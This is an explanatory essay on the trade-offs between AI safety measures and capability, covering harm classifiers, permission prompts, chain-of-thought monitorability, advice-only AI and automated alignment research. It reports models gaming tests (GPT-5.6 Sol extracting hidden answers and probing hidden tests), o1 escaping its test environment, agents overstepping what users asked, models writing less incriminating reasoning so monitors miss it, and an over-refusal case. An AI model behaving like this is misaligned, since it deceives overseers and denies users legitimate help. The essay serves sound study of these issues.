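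These filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate and usually smaller AI models that check requests and answers and block the ones they classify as dangerous. Running a second model costs money. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the company's first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve users. That estimate assumes an efficient implementation and already includes a switch to a smaller model to save computing power. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

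The latest version, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), starts with a check that needs little computation. This check, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while answering. Only the exchanges it flags go on to a filter that needs more computation. Of the four designs the researchers compared, this one was the most robust and needed the least computation. They call its refusal rates on real traffic "acceptable", a more modest claim than they make for its robustness and efficiency.

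Whenever a customer's session involves tools, OpenAI also monitors Astra for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. The company says this has a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a figure.

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in 50 is correct. Raising the catch rate to 99% would stop four more harmful requests, while cutting the rate of wrong blocks to 0.05% would let through about 4,500 more harmless ones. The burden on users therefore depends almost entirely on how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

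Whether 95 correct blocks justify 5,000 wrong ones depends on the harm. That many wrong blocks would be ridiculous for preventing insults but possibly well worth it for preventing a biological attack. Wrong blocks also cluster around certain subjects. If 1% of the million requests were about biology and all the wrong blocks fell on them, half of the biology requests would be wrongly blocked, even though the overall rate of wrong blocks would be only 0.5%.

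Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company deliberately accepted a loss of this kind when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A less capable model answered those queries instead, so users got weaker answers. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help somebody develop a weapon. Dangerous research can also look just like useful research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

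Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't get through, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

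Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until the filter improved. Outsiders can't check that estimate, but it matters to the claim that safety need not slow development. A crude restriction on use let the company release the model sooner, which helped most customers but hurt biologists.

Users can also pay for wrong blocks. Anthropic charges for requests to Opus 5 that a filter blocks before any output if the subject is biology, the development of frontier language models, or distillation (training one model on another's answers). The company says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its filters, and that the filters make the fewest wrong blocks in these categories. In other categories, requests blocked before any output are free.

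### One model with two sets of limits

A company can give different customers different filters. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, isn't available on Claude.ai.

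One of Anthropic's tests suggests how much help the public version withholds. The company asked its models to turn known crashes in the Firefox web browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. With the filters off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 22. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, but users whose requests triggered the filter got help from Opus 4.8 instead. The filter is meant to keep the stronger help from criminals, but it also keeps it from penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and find the weak spots before criminals do.

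Anthropic tries to separate the two groups by sorting the work they ask for into four categories, which SecurityBrief New Zealand lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. According to IT Brief New Zealand, benign use includes patching software and responding to an attack, and low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems. Fable 5 also has a wide "safety margin", which means that its filters block uncertain cases, including some requests that are probably harmless. The company admitted that these safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", CyberScoop reports.

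The filters for Opus 5, released in July, are looser than Fable 5's. They let anyone search for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but still block the same search in compiled binaries, which computers run. Unlike most attackers, defenders usually have the source code of the software they maintain. Anthropic expected the new filters to trigger about 85% less often, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*. In the company's tests, they also blocked much less defensive programming and still caught nearly as many harmful requests.

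This resembles the factories whose safety zones were larger than the formula required. A badly placed boundary caused some of the users' losses, and engineers could reverse those without giving up much protection. The rest are harder to reverse because some legitimate requests look like an attacker's. For example, a hospital's security team may need to check a medical device whose manufacturer won't share the source code.

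OpenAI set similar limits on Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. In September 2026 the company released the model broadly but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, which it planned to give first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it flags as potentially high risk. A researcher flagged by mistake would lose help with legitimate work and might not know why.

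A filter often can't determine the purpose of a request from its text, but a company can learn something about the person who sent it by vetting them. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives members similar access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for biology.

Exempting vetted users is a sensible way to reduce wrong blocks, though it favours people who can easily prove who they are and what they do. A student, or a volunteer who looks for flaws in free software, may do work as useful as that of a scientist at a large drug company but have no employer to vouch for them. Vetting also gives little information about what a person will do later, or who else might get hold of the account. Anthropic therefore lists access controls for these exemptions among its protections.

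### Approving every step

An agent can do damage by acting, so a filter that reads questions and answers isn't enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked for permission before most of these actions on every plan, so that a person could stop a bad one.

An agent that needs 60 approvals for a job and waits 20 seconds for each is idle for 20 minutes. If the user goes to lunch, it may be idle until she comes back.

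Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But many users also avoid being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

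To find out whether people were still paying attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

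The rarity of harm also makes approvals less reliable, because a user who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has learned that the right answer is yes. More frequent requests make each answer less useful as a check. Approval requests may reassure users much as the tiny adjustments did in Dietvorst's experiments, even though most of the testers would have approved the dangerous command.

A programmer working on her own company's database would presumably read more carefully than the testers, who had less to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to justify changing its default. But even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

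#### Asking less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests. It is a closed-off area in which the operating system enforces limits on the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Within these limits, the agent works without asking for approval. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with free access to the network could send out private files, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

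Sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. It works much like Weld and Etzioni's constraints and has similar drawbacks. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and some jobs need access that the sandbox is meant to block.

Another way is to ask for approval according to risk, as Claude Code's "auto mode" does. Reading and searching files need no approval. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo changes. Most other actions go to a filter that decides in the user's place. A fast check screens each action, and a slower one reasons about whatever it flags.

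Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions but also lets more dangerous actions through. In the cases it missed, the filter usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the change's history. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

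When the filter blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user. A mistaken block therefore usually means one more attempt, which is a much smaller burden than having a question refused is for a biologist.

Auto mode stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the vendor showed to 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed. Having people approve every action as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

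Evidence from real work is weaker but consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes. But people chose which mode to use, so differences in the users and their work may partly explain both results.

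In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't make people safe. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic argues similarly for containment, because any probabilistic filter will sometimes miss something.

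#### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users were already moving away from manual approval before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

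Anthropic takes this as a sign that people watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But in 17% of cases they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, which had nothing to do with safety. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which give them more to correct.

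Watching an agent only works while somebody is there, and few people will watch a screen through the longest turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling somewhat. The agent can help by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though nobody knows how often it stopped at the right moments.

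People still exercise judgement when asked to approve something larger than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests to take an action. They may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does show that they aren't approving plans automatically. Even after changing the default, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

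## What is lost by keeping AI readable or less autonomous?

Developers add filters and approval steps to existing systems, but other safety constraints rule out some designs before a system is built. A developer may turn down a cheaper design because nobody could follow its reasoning, or build a system that gives advice but never acts on it. The loss from such a decision is hard to measure because the alternative system usually doesn't exist for comparison.

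### Why people can read a model's reasoning

Researchers call a reasoning model's written steps its chain of thought. A person or a second AI model can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models cheat or manipulate data, their reasoning often reveals it, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The paper, which has about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, uses "monitorability" to mean how well a reader can detect misbehaviour this way.

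Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information upwards through a stack of layers. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model writes, which goes back in at the bottom. If each layer does one step, a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in a row before it has to write something down. For a problem that takes 600 steps in a row, the model needs about ten passes through its layers, with text in between.

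Models learn from human text during pretraining and go on using words much as people do, although the words in a model's reasoning could in principle mean something different to the model than they do to a reader. Korbak and colleagues therefore expect a model's hardest thinking to leave a readable trace. They think many of the most severe harms would probably require hard thinking, but they call this an open question. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, so innocent-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

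### Training methods that developers give up

If a monitor catches a model planning to cheat on a programming test and the developer penalises such thoughts in training, the model may go on cheating but stop writing the plan down, which would leave the developer without that evidence. Korbak and colleagues, citing work from March 2025 by Bowen Baker and others, warn that training the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its answers. A developer who heeds this warning rewards only the final result.

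Keeping a model's chain of thought readable means giving up some useful training, such as the rewards developers might otherwise give for valid steps, a cleaner style or shorter reasoning. In a hypothetical case, a penalty on length could cut the average chain of thought from 10,000 words to 6,000 with no loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, the model would write two thirds more text than necessary. Korbak and colleagues give no real figures. They leave open what kinds of training pressure developers can safely apply, and how much, so the lost capability is an assumption.

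Developers who avoid training a model's reasoning directly, so that it stays readable, may give up some safety benefits. Such training could teach the model to reason in safer ways and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably go ahead with it if it made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

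Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it readable either. In earlier research, language models trained only on outcomes sometimes drifted from legible English, and reasoning models get a lot of this training. If more of it has the same effect on them, preserving readability could mean limiting the training that makes them good at reasoning, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than a few thousand extra words.

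### Reasoning without words

OpenAI has already released a model that does part of its reasoning without words. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), part of GPT-6 Astra's network uses a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes anything. In the 60-layer example, running 20 of the layers ten times would raise the limit from 60 steps to 240.

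The attraction of looped transformers is that they use less computing power. Kahn reports that in studies they have matched standard transformers with 50% to 90% less. A developer who kept the standard design would then need two to ten times as much, which Leike's method would count as a tax of 100% to 900%.

That would be an enormous amount to give up for readability, but there are reasons to doubt it. Kahn doesn't name the studies, so it's unclear how large the models were. A loop repeats the arithmetic on every pass, so running 20 layers ten times takes about as much computation as running 200 layers once. Any saving has to come from somewhere else, such as a smaller network or fewer written words. And OpenAI loops only part of Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that the company would share more about the design later. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what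 OpenAI would have lost by keeping the standard design.

Hidden reasoning has a commercial advantage too, because rivals can't train their own models on text that a model never writes.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about the design were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which advises developers to consider whether to proceed with such a design and to document the decision. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry-wide standard with technical specifications, because other companies may go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

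#### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast, a trade news site, reports a control score of 60.9% for Astra, up from 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" from OpenAI's system card. Monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter output can't fully explain the decline.

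OpenAI's overview is more reassuring than the card. It stresses that most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Part of that improvement could be an artefact of how it was measured. OpenAI's internal monitoring reads the whole record of an agent's work, including its reasoning. If the flags came from a monitor like this, a model that put less incriminating evidence in its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Tests of a model's actions avoid this problem. Astra also did better than Sol in realistic tests of browsing and office work, where it was less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. So the improvement in behaviour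 is probably real, though its size is less certain than the simulation suggests.

It's also unclear how much of the decline is due to the loop. Astra's training data and rewards differ from Sol's, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the loop and compare the two on capability, compute use and readability. Measuring readability need not be expensive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a model's reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can do the scoring from a standard prompt.

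Readability can also save time after an accident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With an unreadable model, OpenAI might have saved on computing but taken much longer to find out what went wrong.

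### Systems that only give advice

A more drastic constraint is to build systems that answer questions and leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2011 and called such a system a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. The program has no goal of its own that tricking her would serve.

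Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as both starting by calculating the action that would best serve some aim. The tool then explains the result to a person, whereas the agent takes the action. If most of the difficulty is in the calculation, people give up little by using a tool and taking the action themselves.

The writer known as Gwern thinks a great deal is lost by keeping AI less autonomous. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that advise, partly because they don't have to wait for slow human decisions. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. If the person takes up 90% of the time, the process can become at most 11% faster.

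People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where humans teamed up with computers, players once won games by choosing well among the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. An AI that picks its own data and experiments should have the same advantage over one that can't. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

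The proof works if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, as Gwern acknowledges, but an agent that is "at least as capable" may be no more capable. Many of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, and a system can make those without acting on the outside world. Language models get much of their knowledge from pretraining, where they learn to predict fixed text. So a system that only advises may answer questions nearly as well as an agent.

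A less autonomous AI will be much worse at getting work done, though how much worse is uncertain. Anthropic's business customers completed more code changes when they stopped approving each step its programming agent took, but they chose that setting themselves, so it may not have caused the increase. A programmer who had to carry out every suggestion by hand would presumably get even less done than one who only had to approve each step.

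Developers have mostly built agents, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, attributes this to user demand. It also warns that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended. OpenAI's o1, for example, escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

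### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, wants to train AI systems in a way that prevents that drift. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to speed up science, check the actions agents propose, and study how to build more intelligent AI safely.

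*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor in more detail, starting with its training data. Suppose somebody writes on a forum that a herb cures migraine. An ordinary language model learns to continue the text in the same style. Bengio's system would learn only that a certain person made this claim on a certain date, and would treat whether the herb works as a separate unknown to estimate.

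For example, suppose one herb in 20 works. Such claims appear on 60% of forums about a herb that works and on 20% of forums about a useless one. After seeing the claim, the probability that this herb works is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement once the evidence is taken into account. Training pushes the system's answers towards it, however confident the people on the forum sound.

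The system can give its estimate directly, or a component called the Explainer can first generate intermediate statements, such as that the herb contains a known painkiller. The predictor then estimates how probable these statements are and averages over them. Users can read the statements, so the design is also meant to keep reasoning readable.

Bengio and colleagues train their system only on a fixed set of data, so that what happens after it answers can never count for or against it in training. A published election forecast can influence the election, and a system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to make them come true. The system is still allowed to predict the effects of its own answers.

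They also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. Both assumptions still need testing.

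LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, concludes in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". It argues that, within this design, the same honest training serves both aims, but it doesn't show that the result would be as capable as an ordinary model built with the same money. The 2026 paper leaves competitive performance to separate assumptions, and it gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished method. Rewriting a large part of the world's text and averaging over explanations could both be expensive.

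There is no finished system yet to compare with other AI systems. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. When Patriquin visited its office in July 2026 for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), it had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. That month Nvidia, whose chief executive wants AI to develop as fast as possible, donated computing resources. In September Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding. LawZero's research page in November 2026 listed papers but no released model. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, the first working products should follow in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

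BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany to* reports that when the funding was announced, Bengio said that "safety is itself a core capability" and that innovation and public safety can advance together. But he doesn't treat the design as a reason to carry on at full speed. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI systems.

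### Turning an adviser back into an agent

Advice has effects only when somebody acts on it, but an adviser with enough followers can change the world much as an agent does. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives Google Maps as an example. It controls no cars, but countless drivers follow its directions, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse it of making traffic worse. Gwern calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool. They could ignore its directions, but people check a tool less as they come to trust it.

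A program can also take the driver's place. It could list 1,000 possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to raise a company's profits, carry it out and repeat. The predictor would still have no goal, but the whole system would pursue profit. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might itself suggest a setup like this, because the AI is one of its owner's most useful resources. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that good advice-only models would speed things up once agents arrived, since the planning ability would already exist.

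Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor inside an agent, and their safety argument doesn't cover the result. LawZero is itself working on ways to build such agents. It argues that the agent's goal would be in code that people can inspect, and that a guardrail would block actions whose estimated risk is too high. That would be an improvement on a goal hidden in a model's weights, but an owner who cared mainly about profit could loosen or remove the guardrail.

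How much capability people lose by limiting AI's autonomy depends on whether the limit also covers programs that act on the AI's answers. If anyone may write such programs, people lose little capability but get little protection from agents. Banning the programs would mean people couldn't use AI for any task that needs fast, repeated action, such as defending a computer network during an attack. Gwern gives good reasons to think this loss would be large, but he doesn't measure it.

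LawZero's planned guardrail would let agents act but first check the actions they propose. This would take extra computation and block some harmless actions by mistake. Under the rule in the 2026 paper, the guardrail blocks an action if taking it would raise the odds of harm by too large a factor compared with doing nothing. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million would count about the same as raising it from 1% to 2%, because both roughly double the odds. A strict setting could therefore stop a lot of harmless work. Once the guardrail works, LawZero could measure how much by running the same agent with and without it.

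## When does safety work make AI more capable?

Running the same agent with and without a guardrail might also show a gain. An agent that deletes the wrong files leaves its owner with more work than before, so a check that stops it could save more time than it takes. Jensen Huang called choosing between safety and speed "a false choice" when he spoke to Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce at a conference in September 2026, according to Mint.

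### The commercial case for alignment

Huang thinks market forces already restrain AI companies, presumably because few customers want a product that its maker can't control. Mark Zuckerberg goes further and treats alignment as part of what customers are paying for.

Safety work can make an AI agent more useful by reducing how much people need to check its work. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and an agent one. If she has to spend six hours checking the agent's work, she saves three hours. If she trusts it enough to check for only one hour, she saves eight. The agent is then worth more than twice as much to her, although its test scores haven't changed. A developer who wants to sell agents for long, unsupervised jobs has to make them reliable first, and much of that work is safety work.

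In Meta's letter *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg writes that people won't adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive details and tasks. He uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and values instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. He complains that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Alignment in his sense would have made that model more useful.

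The letter's claim about speed is narrower than "false choice" suggests. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend it engineers, so that it can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems early. Developers would also help the police identify people who misuse AI. He says these steps would make deployment safer "without slowing the pace of model innovation", which is plausible because the work can go on while training continues. But these steps prepare the outside world for the model without changing the model itself.

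Zuckerberg also concedes that when American developers are more than a few months ahead, taking more time to reduce new risks may be safer. He warns that in other cases even a month's delay could lose them the lead. Meta itself held back its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His disagreement with people who want a slower pace is therefore partly about how often safety requires a delay.

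The letter's weakest argument is that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with those people's interests. This follows only if people refuse to use what they don't trust, but in the Melbourne survey, at least a fifth of respondents regularly used AI without being willing to trust it.

### A model that cheats

The best recent example of an unsafe habit that also makes a product worse comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this measures human working time, not how long the model can run.

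METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

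The rule for scoring cheating makes a big difference to a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the tester discards those four attempts. Its time horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. METR's figures for Sol differed far more than this.

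| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about what Claude Opus 4.6 managed.

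Customers should care most about the lowest figure. A company that asks for working software and gets software that only passes the tests has to do the job again, and may not discover the problem until later. But the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure how much capability OpenAI would gain by making Sol honest, because some of the tasks Sol cheated on may have been too hard for it to do properly. The result shows that cheating makes the model less useful, though nobody knows by how much.

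### Automating safety research

Safety work would also slow developers less if machines could do more of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can, using agents that run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, checked the score and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. A monitor rejected methods that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used the test data.

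The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across those tests. For n tests, this is the nth root of the product of the shares, so a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

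Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For deception they closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. The improvements also carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

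#### What happened to capability

Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows that scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell after every fix, and by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them. Chen and his co-authors also measured two other capabilities before and after each fix. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, were level or higher for eight of the ten fixes, and scores on school maths for seven. The fix for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) lowered the maths score by 10 points.

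The researchers accepted these methods because each drop in score was within the margin of error. The maths and instruction tests had only 200 questions, so a method could lower scores by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that their check "rules out a collapse" but can't certify that capability is unchanged.

Ten drops in ten tests are also unlikely to be chance. If the fixes had no effect on instruction following, the probability would be about one in 1,024, the same as tossing ten tails in a row. The true probability is higher, because all ten tests used the same 200 prompts and some of the fixes started from the same model. A real safety tax is still the most likely explanation, and it affected an ability that customers notice. Instruction following also suffered most in Niu's null-space experiments. Customers may want a model that is both honest and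 good at following instructions, as Zuckerberg says, but training for one can damage the other.

#### What happened to time

The study's results on speed are more encouraging. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If such results hold up, automated research could greatly reduce the calendar time that safety work takes.

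These gains may not hold up. The agents optimised for the same kind of automated audit that the researchers used to compare the two models, and nobody tested whether the gains last through further training. Chen and his co-authors also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. Experiments would then be long and expensive, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

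Where no good test exists, automation could even make things worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated researchers could produce a convincing safety argument with a systematic error that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then go ahead with false confidence, when a known failure would have given it a reason to stop.

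A monitor detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

### Harms that buyers don't see

Markets reward safety that customers can observe. Customers notice when an agent deletes a file or invents a source, and they can switch to another company. But suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this happen, so in practice it can't tell this model from one that never does it, and has no reason to pay more for the safer one.

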